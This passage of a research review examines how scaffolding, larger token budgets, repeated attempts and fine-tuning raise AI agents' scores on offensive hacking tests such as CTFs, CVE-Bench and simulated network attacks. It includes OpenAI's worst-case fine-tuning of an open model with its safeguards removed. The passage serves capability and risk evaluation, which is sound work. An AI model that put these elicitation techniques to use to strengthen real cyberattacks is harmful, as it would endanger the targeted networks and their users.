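A failed search for a better scaffold is weak evidence of a ceiling, as another comparison in the same paper illustrates. HGM, a self-improvement method designed for coding agents, solved 25.0% of the CVE-Bench tasks without descriptions after 640 evaluations with Kimi K2.5. CyberEvolver solved 37.5% with at most 16 attempts per task. Most of HGM's variants had changed only the code around the agent's tools. If HGM had been the only search tried, its long and mostly fruitless effort would have seemed to support the near-ceiling reading.

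A stricter design tunes the agent on some tasks and tests it on others. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) split 90 InterCode-CTF tasks into 54 for development and 36 for testing. Using Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an older open model, they improved the test score by more than 40% relative to the baseline with eight hours of computing on one high-end GPU. However, they examined five methods, including repeated attempts and further training of the model, and only one involved rewriting the agent's workflow. The 40% figure is therefore better evidence of an elicitation gap than of a scaffold effect.

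### When the scaffold does the work

A higher score with a new scaffold does not always mean that the model had untapped ability. Riegler and colleagues tested a tiny model of 1.2 billion parameters on a C program of about 550 lines, in which they had planted nine vulnerabilities. Their full pipeline found all nine. When they removed the hand-built parts, the same model identified the right line of code for two and could not trigger any of the nine.

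The researchers designed much of the full pipeline themselves. They wrote patterns that match suspicious code, prepared inputs likely to crash the program, and added a standard tool that detects memory errors. The patterns and prepared inputs produced seven of the nine discoveries. Specialised searches of the source code found the other two, and the model's only credited contribution duplicated one of those. The team had also used these same nine vulnerabilities to revise the pipeline through five versions. An earlier version scored 100% because it read the answers in code comments.

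Riegler and colleagues accept that the nine-out-of-nine result is close to an artefact of this tuning, and they base their argument on the gap between the two results. The experiment provides little evidence about strong models, since they tested only one very weak one. But it shows an ambiguity in every elicitation result, because a scaffold that contains the solution adds someone else's ability to the model's own.

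Most scaffolds fall between these extremes. The attack patterns in UK AISI's new prompts supplied some expert knowledge, but the model still had to recognise where it applied. CyberEvolver's changes were written by language models, so they could have contained little human knowledge of the particular targets. The distinction matters for Deng and colleagues' argument that newer models no longer need what older scaffolds supplied. It matters less for decisions about risk, because attackers can write prompts and patterns too.

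### Open competitions

A single team may miss an improvement that another would find quickly. Palisade Research therefore invited outside teams to enter AI agents in two hacking competitions in March 2025. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports the results. AI vs. Humans had 20 cryptography and reverse engineering challenges, none of which required connecting to another machine. Cyber Apocalypse had 62 challenges, which were more varied.

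| Agent | How the team built it | AI vs. Humans, of 20 | Cyber Apocalypse, of 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Custom scaffold, about 500 hours | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade's Claude Code | Standard product with a CTF prompt | 19 | 5 |
| FCT | Not described | 19 | – |
| Imperturbable | Modified EnIGMA and Claude Code, 17 hours | 19 | – |
| Cyagent | Not described | 18 | – |
| Project S1ngularity | Not described | 14 | – |
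| Palisade's ReAct&Plan | The 2024 InterCode-CTF agent | 14 | 2 |
| Palisade's Aider | General coding agent | – | 3 |

Palisade had set the difficulty of the first competition by running ReAct&Plan on older challenges, aiming for AI to solve about half the tasks. ReAct&Plan, which had come close to a perfect score on InterCode-CTF three months earlier, solved 14 tasks in the competition, and four other agents solved 19.

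The results do not show that elaborate agents were better. An agent that took 500 hours to build tied with a standard coding product and with an agent that took 17 hours, most of them apparently spent adjusting prompts. But all three solved every challenge except one, so the competition could not have revealed much difference between them. CAI did finish first among the AI teams, 30 minutes ahead of the next agent according to *CAI* (2025), its developers' own account.

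In Cyber Apocalypse, the custom agent solved 20 challenges, four times as many as its nearest rival. This was because about two thirds of the challenges required a connection to an external machine, which Petrov and Volkov acknowledge Palisade's set-up was not designed for. All three of the weaker agents were Palisade's, so a shared fault could have held them all back. If Palisade had run the event without outsiders, the best result would have been five challenges.

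These competitions are evidence about agents as a whole, because the teams chose their own models and the paper does not list them. Some of the gap between 14 and 19 may come from stronger models. Even the outside teams' scores are only lower bounds, because the effort was limited. The prize fund was $7,500, and none of the nine companies specialising in AI hacking that Palisade had invited took part, though one it had not invited did. Scores also depend on test conditions. CAI later came last in Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' comparison, where it had a tight spending cap.

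### Specialist companies and developers' own scores

The companies that stayed away have sometimes published their own results. In August 2025, XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing and released the benchmark of the same name, disputed OpenAI's assessment that GPT-5's hacking ability was comparable to its predecessors'. Irregular's *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities*, which summarises tests for OpenAI's safety documentation, describes the model as smarter than earlier ones but not yet a dependable tool for attackers. De Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, agree that GPT-5 on its own performs as OpenAI expected, but claim that it doubled the performance of XBOW's agent.

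This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the doubling compares GPT-5 with earlier models that also ran inside XBOW's agent. Kellogg (2025) describes the company's chart of success rates on an internal set of tests, where Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored about 25%, Claude Opus 4.1 just under 60%, and GPT-5 about 85%. The chart has no scores for a plain scaffold, so it cannot show how much XBOW's agent contributed.

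If GPT-5 seemed only slightly better than earlier models in OpenAI's tests but much better in XBOW's agent, a stronger scaffold may have let it show an advantage that a weaker one hid. In that case, scaffolding gains would grow as models get stronger. But differences between the tasks could explain the contrast equally well, and only running both scaffolds on the same tasks could settle the question.

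Project Naptime remains a cleaner case because Glazunov and Brand beat Meta's scores for GPT-4 Turbo on the same tests, but OpenAI developed that model, not Meta. Vaughan gives an example from outside security that does involve a model developer's own scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% on Terminal-Bench in Anthropic's Claude Code and 74.7% in Terminus-KIRA, an outside scaffold. None of these examples shows a specialist beating a model developer's published hacking score with the same model on the same tasks.

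### The same effort on successive models

Testing whether such gains are shrinking requires the same tuning effort on an older and a newer model. UK AISI reported its two-week experiment for only one model. AgentFlow used one model on TerminalBench-2 and another on Chrome. Deng and colleagues tuned PentestGPT v2 but did not run it on GPT-4o or GPT-5.

Fan and colleagues come closest, since they ran the same search with the same budget on four models. This table averages their results across the test sets, counting the two versions of CVE-Bench separately.

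| Model | Minimal agent, 16 attempts (%) | Evolving agent (%) | Gain in points | Gain without AutoPenBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 21.8 | 39.5 | 17.7 | 10.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 28.1 | 41.8 | 13.7 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.6 | 38.4 | 9.8 | 10.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 39.4 | 52.5 | 13.1 | 13.4 |

The weakest model, Qwen3, gained the most, which seems to support the claim that gains shrink as models grow stronger. But this result depends on AutoPenBench, where Qwen3 went from solving 8 of the 33 tasks to 21. Without that test, the strongest model gained the most and the other three gained almost equally. The four models also come from four different companies, so they are not successive generations, and none was among the strongest closed models of the time.

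Automated search could make a proper test practical because it can start from the same minimal agent for each model and make the same number of attempts. Human engineers cannot easily repeat the same effort, because they bring what they learned from the first model to the second. The experiment would need two or three generations of models from one developer, and tasks that even the newest model mostly fails with the starting scaffold. The same model would also need to rewrite the scaffold in every run. If each model rewrites its own, a newer one may gain more because it is better at writing scaffolds, and the elicitation gap could widen as models improve.

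## Larger token budgets and repeated attempts

A tester can also keep the same scaffold and let the agent work longer or retry after a failure. If either change raises scores substantially, a published score can be far below the model's limit even when every available scaffold gives the same result.

### How a cap limits a score

When an agent uses up its token budget, the scaffold stops the run and the tester records a failure, even if the agent was one command away from the flag. The budget often runs out sooner than its size suggests, because the count normally includes everything the model reads, and a ReAct agent rereads its whole history at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the history, the total after n turns is 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2, so a budget of 2.5 million tokens runs out after about 70 turns.

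The context window, which is the most text a model can take in at once, soon limits how much of a bigger budget an agent can use. In the same example, a window of 200,000 tokens is full at turn 200, when the agent has used about 20 million tokens, so it could not use all of a 50-million-token budget. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the scaffold replaces older history with a summary so the agent can continue. According to *Slipstream* (2026), compaction has become routine in long runs, and many systems trigger it well before the window is full because models handle very long contexts poorly. If the scaffold in the example cut the history to 10,000 tokens whenever it reached 130,000, a budget of 50 million tokens would last about 720 turns.

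Compaction only helps if the summary keeps what the agent will need. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied this on software-engineering tasks. The model summarises its goal, completed actions, unresolved errors and likely next steps, then continues with that summary and the last two turns. They kept the model doing the tasks the same and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. The score on 200 tasks was 49.0% with the worst summariser and 55.5% with the best.

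Compaction can also lower a score. Li and colleagues gave two models ordinary training on software tasks, then tested each with and without compaction. Compaction lowered the smaller model's score from 52.5% to 48.2% and raised the larger model's from 58.3% to 62.5%. The comparison covers only two models, but it suggests that an agent needs both a scaffold that condenses its history and a model that can work from the condensed version.

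Some models cannot use a larger budget even before their context windows fill up. When Wei and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B-Coder more turns on hacking puzzles, it often got stuck repeating the same command.

### Fifty million tokens per attempt

In March 2026, UK AISI and Irregular, the company that had tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, reported a joint study in which they raised the usual limits by a factor of 10 to 50. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes the study. Each organisation ran some of its own private hacking tasks on models released up to the end of November 2025. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and gave the agents a compaction tool. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns and used a method similar to compaction.

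Success rates kept rising as the budgets grew. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were unsolved at 10 million tokens but solved at 50 million. Both older and newer models improved, but newer ones gained more. UK AISI writes that extra budget had rarely changed results until recently, because many models lost track of their progress or failed to recover from mistakes. If so, a modest token cap did little to distort earlier results and became misleading only around the end of 2025.

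UK AISI's success rates rose by about the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. It gives the hypothetical example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and "might reach" 30% at 50 million. The budget grows 25-fold, or 4.64 doublings, so the score rises about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the model would need another 5.6 doublings to reach 60%, or about 2.4 billion tokens per attempt. The straight line must flatten somewhere below 100%, but the example shows that even when a score is still rising, raising it much further can take many times more tokens.

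However, the budgets in the study were affordable. A run with UK AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's runs averaged under $1 on easier tasks and up to $20 on most others, with a few hard tasks approaching $100. The expense comes from running many tasks several times each.

UK AISI acknowledges that it could not separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. Agents needed compaction to spend the larger budgets, so part of the gain may come from the compaction tool. This matters little for whether scores at ordinary budgets were near the ceiling, since they could be improved either way. It matters more for the claim that newer models gain more, because the tool might have suited them better. UK AISI replies that the models it compared had the same type of scaffold, which suggests that the ability to use a long run depends on the model.

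McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the institute later tested the trend on more models in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They analysed five runs per task on 71 CTF tasks, using ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, by at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in budget. Newer models also tended to gain more points from a tenfold increase once they had begun to solve tasks. The rank correlation between this gain and release date was 0.944, where 1 would mean that every model gained more than all its predecessors.

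Saturation cannot explain this pattern, because it would shrink the newest models' gains. But measuring gains in percentage points may exaggerate the trend. Doubling the odds of success adds about 8 points to a score of 10% and 17 points to a score of 50%, so a weak model can gain fewer points than a stronger one even when their odds improve by the same factor.

In the task-level results, the newest model needed roughly a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on CTF tasks that both could solve, according to the fitted trend. It was also about 49 percentage points more likely to solve a task of average difficulty in at least two of its five runs. Newer models therefore need fewer tokens for tasks their predecessors could solve, but they can use a large budget on harder tasks that their predecessors could not solve at all.

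### The same effect on a public test

In *Beyond Success Rate*, a study from outside the institute, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) found that budget had a large effect at much smaller sums. They ran current models on 39 Cybench tasks, three times each, using a ReAct agent with compaction. They limited each run to $2.10, then checked which successes had come before the agent had spent $0.80.

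| Model | Solved within $0.80 | Solved within $2.10 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 |

An extra $1.30 per run raised Opus 4.8's score by about twice the gap between the best and worst of the three GPT-5 agents in Bouchari and colleagues' study. GPT-5.5 gained few points, but it had few tasks left to solve. The larger budget removed about 31% of its failures, compared with 42% for Opus 4.8 and 43% for DeepSeek, so the benefit differed less across the three models than the gains in points suggest.

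The lower-budget scores come from cutting off completed runs at the lower budget, as do UK AISI's curves. The agents were not told their budgets. An agent told it had only $0.80 might have worked faster and solved more, so the true effect of a tight cap could be somewhat smaller.

Refusals, not token budgets, caused some of the low scores in the same study. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 runs and scored zero. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% at first and 87.2% after OpenAI verified the researchers' account, although other conditions may have changed between the two dates.

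### The 2.5-million-token cap

UK AISI still uses a low token cap for one of its best-known measurements, the 80% time horizon. This is the length of task, in an expert's working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by UK AISI in May 2026, estimates this horizon on the institute's own CTF tasks, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple scaffold. In February, the institute had estimated that the horizon of leading models was doubling every 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

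The institute writes that both the cap and the simple scaffold understate what models can do. It keeps them so that results from different years remain comparable, and because without the cap, the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate the horizon. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once the institute removed the cap.

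The cap handicaps models so that an easy test stays informative. This is a reasonable way to track progress, but it makes the published horizon a poor guide to what a model could achieve. In the institute's follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon of frontier models from roughly 2 hours to 14.

The size of that increase is uncertain. The longest task in the suite was 12 hours in May, so the 14-hour estimate is probably longer than any task the agents attempted. The follow-up also used a statistical fit to calculate horizons at a budget where the May analysis had considered them impossible to calculate. But another model's horizon rose about sixfold, from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, which is well within the range of the tasks.

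A fixed token cap also affects the measured rate of progress. For models released over the past year, progress was about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the horizon were doubling every 80 days at the lower budget, it would double every 50 days at the higher one. Scores at a fixed budget are comparable, but only as measures of what models can do with that budget.

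The follow-up offers an explanation for why the cap matters so much. For each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, it compares the fewest tokens used in any successful run with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week-long task would take billions according to the fitted relationship. A cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine the time horizon.

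### A 32-step attack

The effect of token budgets is easiest to see in cyber ranges because a single attempt takes so long. The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which UK AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. Agents could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. No model completed the range with a budget below 30 million, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported that none could do it.

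The May results include a newer version of Mythos Preview than the one in UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April. The newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. These networks had no active defenders, and the agents began with access to them, so the results do not show how the models would fare against a guarded target.

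UK AISI expects scores to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. However, only three of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on The Last Ones were still improving at the token limit. Mythos Preview had levelled off near the top, with few steps left to complete. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off much earlier in the attack, apparently because it could not do the next steps, so more tokens alone would probably not have raised its score much, at least with this scaffold.

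### One long attempt or many short ones

A budget of 50 million tokens could also be split into 25 separate attempts of 2 million each. In UK AISI's example, the model succeeds 5% of the time at that length. The 25 attempts would therefore solve between 5% of the tasks, if the model always solved the same ones, and 72%, if it had an independent 5% chance on each attempt. A single 50-million-token attempt would solve 30%. Repeated attempts help when the agent fails by chance, but an agent that runs out of tokens needs a longer attempt. For example, no number of 2-million-token attempts would complete The Last Ones.

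Agents can also learn from failed attempts. Wei and colleagues tested this on InterCode-CTF, the high-school test on which Palisade's agent had also gained from repeated attempts. After each failure, the same model read the log and added advice to the instructions for the next attempt. This solved more tasks than simply trying again and took only one extra model call per attempt.

Learning from failures in this way was the most effective of their five methods. It raised the share of test tasks solved from 58% in a single attempt to at least 81%, for under $36 of computing. Repetition and longer runs also helped, but with diminishing returns. Further training on just 33 of the model's own successful runs raised its score on unseen tasks. Training for twice as long made its attempts more alike, so it gained less from repeated attempts.

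The later CyberEvolver study fits these results, since revising the scaffold after each failure helped far more than extra independent attempts did. Even when pass@k from independent attempts has levelled off, further attempts may therefore still help an attacker who reads the logs. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers increase attempts and turns until scores stop rising, and show that they have stopped.

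Independent attempts may help less as models improve. On five tests outside security, McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short attempts that shared the same total token budget. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget on all five tests, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten attempts than with one on a set of terminal tasks. The researchers did not run this comparison on hacking tasks.

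### OpenAI's attempt to find the worst case

The strongest support for a near-ceiling reading comes from OpenAI. In August 2025, the company was preparing to release gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and retrain, and wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to find out that used OpenAI's own training methods and assumed an attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing.

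They trained the model on 264 CTF challenges, with a terminal and a web browser, and held back the professional-level challenges for the final test. The trained model scored slightly higher on those than the original did, but the difference was within the margin of error. Both scored below o3, an OpenAI model released in April 2025. On five small cyber ranges, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

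Wallace and colleagues then trained gpt-oss on successful runs by a stronger model. They also tried a form of best-of-k sampling in which the model proposed several commands at each step and tried to pick the best. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

Their explanation is that there was little left to gain. The original model never refused a hacking task, so removing its safeguards made no difference, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively to act as an agent. The browser hardly helped either, since the trained model did not try to use it in 74% of runs and found useful information with it in only 4%. The difference in agent training may also explain why Wei and colleagues got so much more from Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an older model that had less of it.

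This supports the near-ceiling reading, because a capable team tried hard to raise a score and mostly failed. But the evidence is stronger for training and for choosing between commands than it is for scaffolds. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were basic and that more elaborate ones might have scored higher. It seems a scaffold could also reduce many of the failures they describe, such as misjudging time limits on tools, making formatting errors and giving up on promising approaches too early. Palisade had raised GPT-4o's score partly by fixing problems like these.

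The success rate did not reach a clear limit as whole attempts were repeated. Wallace and colleagues fitted the curve pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α), where k is the number of attempts, p is the chance of success in one attempt, and α accounts for attempts tending to fail in the same way. They estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional challenges with 367 attempts at each. This is an extrapolation, but it means the model's practical limit depends on whether the attacker can make hundreds of attempts.

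### Whether the result holds for 2026 models

The budget studies did not retrain any models, so they are not evidence against OpenAI's finding about training. That finding may apply even more strongly to newer models, if their developers have already done more of the work that an attacker would otherwise do. But it comes from one model, gpt-oss, and a developer deciding whether to release a model has an interest in finding that attackers could add little to it.

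The finding is much weaker evidence that scores in general are near their limits. It predates the models that UK AISI and Irregular found could use token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Even o3, which outscored gpt-oss in OpenAI's tests, was among the ten models still improving at 50 million tokens. Scaffolding was also still helping at the end of 2025, when two weeks of scaffolding work at UK AISI added nearly 10 points to a leading model's score.

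When a 2026 model is tested with a few million tokens on tasks it often fails, its score is therefore probably not close to the best it could achieve. A score is more likely to be near that limit when the tester has raised the token budget and shown that performance stopped improving, as it did for Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones.

### Less from structure, more from budget

Gains from elaborate structure may be falling while gains from larger budgets rise. Both trends could arise because a model that can keep track of a long task unaided has less need for separate planners and note-keepers, and can use many more tokens before it loses track of the task. The evidence for rising gains from budget is better than the evidence for falling gains from structure, which rests largely on Deng and colleagues' comparison of a few weak systems.

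Compaction complicates this because it is itself scaffolding, and long runs depend on it. It may also become a skill that models learn in training. Li and colleagues trained models to write better summaries as part of solving the task, and developers used the method to train the open model GLM-5.2. If this becomes common, some gains that once came from the scaffold will appear as improvements in the model, which will be another reason for the gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds to shrink.

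A direct test would run several scaffolds on successive models at both small and large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues used a single ReAct-style scaffold, which they list as a limitation, and most scaffold comparisons have used short tasks or tight caps. How a scaffold manages memory would hardly matter in a 70-turn run but could decide the outcome of a 700-turn one. A small gap between scaffolds at 2 million tokens is therefore weak evidence that the gap would be small at 50 million.

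## Evidence from outside computer security

If newer models need less scaffolding because they plan better and lose track less often, they should need less of it for programming and web research as well as for hacking. Researchers in those fields have tested whether scaffolding matters less as models improve, with more models and tasks than Deng and colleagues used when they found narrowing gaps among penetration-testing systems. One of these researchers also registered a prediction before collecting data.

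### Convergence on SWE-bench

SWE-bench consists of real bug reports from open-source projects. The agent edits the project's code, and hidden tests check whether the bug is gone. Most studies use SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks that people have reviewed.

UK AISI tracked how the strongest model of the day scored on SWE-bench in a simple ReAct agent and in the best scaffold that outsiders had built. The gap peaked in late 2024, when the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. At that time, the newest model in a simple agent scored below the previous generation's best agent, so a good scaffold raised scores more than a new generation of models did. Later results suggest the gap is narrowing, though saturation of the benchmark or the lag in building new scaffolds might explain this.

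The survey by Guo and colleagues is weak evidence of the same narrowing. Scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet range from 33.6% to 53.6% across six scaffolds, and scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range from 73.2% to 77.6% across three. But the 33.6% score dates from June 2024, before the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet existed, and the other five lie between 49.0% and 53.6%, a range about as narrow as the Opus one. The Opus range also covers fewer scaffolds and mixes two models, since the 73.2% belongs to Opus 4 and the other two scores to Opus 4.5.

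Following the same two scaffolds across several models is more informative. SWE-agent gives the model tools for viewing and editing files. A simpler version, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes it as a loop with one prompt template, one terminal tool, the full history, and limits on cost and steps. The scores below come from the survey.

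| Model | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent with tools | Gain in points | Odds ratio | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 1.54 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 | 1.42 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | 5.6 | 1.31 | 17% |

The larger scaffold adds roughly half as many points for the stronger models, but much of that drop is because they had fewer failures left to fix. The drop of 4.8 points could also be due to chance, since its standard error is about 4 points if the four scores are independent.

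OpenHands, a much larger scaffold with a web browser and its own programming environment, shows a steeper decline. The survey *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its lead over mini-SWE-agent was 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 5.5 with Sonnet 4 and 0.8 with Opus 4.5. The last comparison somewhat favors mini-SWE-agent because it ran with extended reasoning. With medium reasoning, mini-SWE-agent scored 74.4%, which would put OpenHands 3.2 points ahead.

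These results support the claim that a very simple scaffold now fixes bugs about as well as an elaborate one. They are weaker evidence that scores are near the model's limit, because Anthropic reported 80.9% for Opus 4.5 in its own scaffold, 3.3 points above the OpenHands score.

### Terminal-Bench and larger programming tasks

Guo and colleagues also analysed the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the command-line test on which AgentFlow had raised Claude Opus 4.6's score. It is probably a better guide to hacking than SWE-bench, because the agent has to choose each command in light of what the last one returned. The gaps there are still wide:

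| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.9% (mini-SWE-agent) | 49.6% (Codex) | 15.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% (Terminus 2) | 78.4% (SageAgent) | 13.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% (Claude Code) | 76.4% (Meta-Harness) | 18.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% (Gemini CLI) | 80.2% (TongAgents) | 20.8 |

Of the 20 models with results from at least three scaffolds, 14 had scores that varied by 10 points or more between scaffolds. Teams chose their own settings and versions, so this is not a controlled experiment. Speed also matters. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the Terminus 2 scaffold ran out of time on 20.7% of attempts, compared with 8.1% for Mux.

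Two scaffolds on the same leaderboard did converge. Codex beat Terminus 2 by 14.4 points with GPT-5 and by 8.9 with GPT-5.2, and the odds ratio fell from 1.81 to 1.44. So one existing scaffold's advantage over another can shrink while the full range stays wide, because engineers keep building better scaffolds. PentestGPT v2 likewise kept the range wide among hacking agents.

The type of task matters too. Hu and colleagues ran mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, a full-featured coding agent, with ten open models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. On bug fixing, OpenCode helped weaker models most, and its advantage shrank as models got stronger. The pattern reversed on two tests with larger, more open-ended jobs, such as writing a whole program, where only the stronger models could reliably benefit from the more complex scaffold.

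The researchers then added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and tested each on whole-program tasks. Purpose-built file tools and task-specific sub-agents helped most consistently. Automatic shortening of the history and general-purpose sub-agents sometimes lowered scores. All the parts together raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 7.4 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 6.2. In these tests, the models had their reasoning mode switched off and could take at most 300 steps per task, whereas the test normally allows 1,000.

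If hacking follows the same pattern, the differences between scaffolds could shrink on the short puzzles that most security comparisons use but not on long network attacks.

### METR's comparison with commercial agents

METR mostly measures task length with two scaffolds of its own, a ReAct agent and Triframe. In Triframe, an adviser suggests a strategy before every action, several actors propose what to do next, and several raters choose between the proposals. Critics suspected that commercial coding agents would score much higher because so much work has gone into them. METR tested this with two models in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026).

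METR estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, or recalculating the result many times on random resamples of the data. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's ReAct agent in 50.7% of the resamples, which is a tie. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5% of them, so Triframe probably did a little better, although the difference is not statistically significant.

The first runs allowed 8 million tokens per attempt for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Claude Code's results had not clearly levelled off, so METR repeated the Claude Code runs with 32 million tokens, but the estimate barely changed.

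The commercial agents had some handicaps. Their makers designed them for users who check in on the work, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more, though no user was there to reply. METR thinks prompts telling the agents not to give up early might have improved their scores moderately. METR also ran Codex with GPT-5 rather than the version OpenAI had trained for Codex.

The comparison is good evidence that METR's simple scaffolds were competitive, but it is not evidence of a trend. METR had also found no major improvement from Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025, so the gap was apparently small from the start.

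### A registered prediction about GAIA

The most careful test of whether gaps shrink is the one by Starace, who published the hypotheses and the design in May 2026, before collecting the data. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The experiment used 53 questions from the easier level and 86 from the next level up. Five models attempted each question three times in each of three scaffolds:

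- **ReAct**, the standard single loop.
- **Planner-actor-rater**, in which one role plans, one acts and one decides whether the answer is good enough.
- **Planner-then-executor**, in which the model writes a plan without any tools and then follows it from a fresh prompt.

Starace predicted that the three leading models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) would have smaller scaffold gaps than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives the gaps in percentage points. A software fault ended 314 runs, and the results depend on whether those runs count as failures or are left out.

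| Model | Easier level, faults count as failures | Easier level, faults left out | Harder level, faults count as failures | Harder level, faults left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The prediction held on the easier questions when the faulty runs were left out. Among the Claude models, the gap fell from 25 points to 13 to 3 as the models got stronger. The prediction failed on the harder questions, because Opus 4.7 had the largest gap. A statistical test confirmed that scaffolds affect some models more than others, but the effect did not shrink consistently as models got stronger.

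The failure is largely due to Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the three leading models still had a smaller average gap (17 points) than the two others (24). Starace offers two explanations, and the data don't show which is right. A poor scaffold may waste more of a strong model's ability when the task is hard. Or the easier questions may have left Opus too little room to improve, which would have hidden an existing gap.

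### How far to trust the failed prediction

Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. Only the Claude models had incomplete sets of runs, and the software fault affected only the two structured scaffolds. For Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, the fault ended 43 of the 258 planner-actor-rater runs. The gap would be 14 points if all 43 had failed and 31 if all had succeeded. The 28-point figure assumes that they would have done about as well as the rest. That may be too generous, since the fault occurred during web research and may have hit the questions that needed the most research. But even a 14-point gap is substantial for one of the strongest models of the time.

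The difference in tools is a more serious problem. The ReAct agent operated a web browser page by page, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Starace calls the comparison between these two structured scaffolds the clean one, and its results are different. On the harder questions, the two scaffolds' scores differed by 26 points with Haiku 4.5, 3 with Sonnet 4.6 and 1 with Opus 4.7. The gap was 11 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4 with GPT-5.5. When the tools are the same, the Claude results fit the original prediction, but Gemini is an exception.

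Tools might also explain why the planner-actor-rater scaffold clearly beat ReAct on the harder questions with all three Claude models but not with Gemini or GPT-5.5. The search tool used each company's own search service where one was available, so part of the apparent difference between model families could come from the search services.

Starace had planned to run the models with reasoning on, but turned it off because costs were unpredictable in pilot runs. A separate planning step probably helps more when the model cannot think at length before acting, so the gaps might be smaller in normal use. However, in Deng and colleagues' tests, the gap between older hacking systems was about the same with extended reasoning as without it.

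The smallest gaps in the table may be due to chance, since even three identical scaffolds would show a gap of a few points. With GPT-5.5, chance could explain the difference between any two scaffolds at either level.

These flaws weaken the evidence that stronger models need elaborate control loops. They matter less for interpreting a published score, because tools are part of the scaffold. The ReAct agent was the standard agent supplied with a widely used set of tests, so a tester could easily have published the low score Opus 4.7 got with it.

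### A scaffold whose gains did shrink

*DeReAct* (Vohra, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern on GAIA. Its scaffold adds two supervisors to a ReAct agent. A critic can block a command before it runs. A context manager records what the environment has confirmed, leaving out the agent's unverified reasoning, and decides whether the task is finished. The tests covered 165 GAIA questions and 489 SWE-bench tasks, with three attempts at each.

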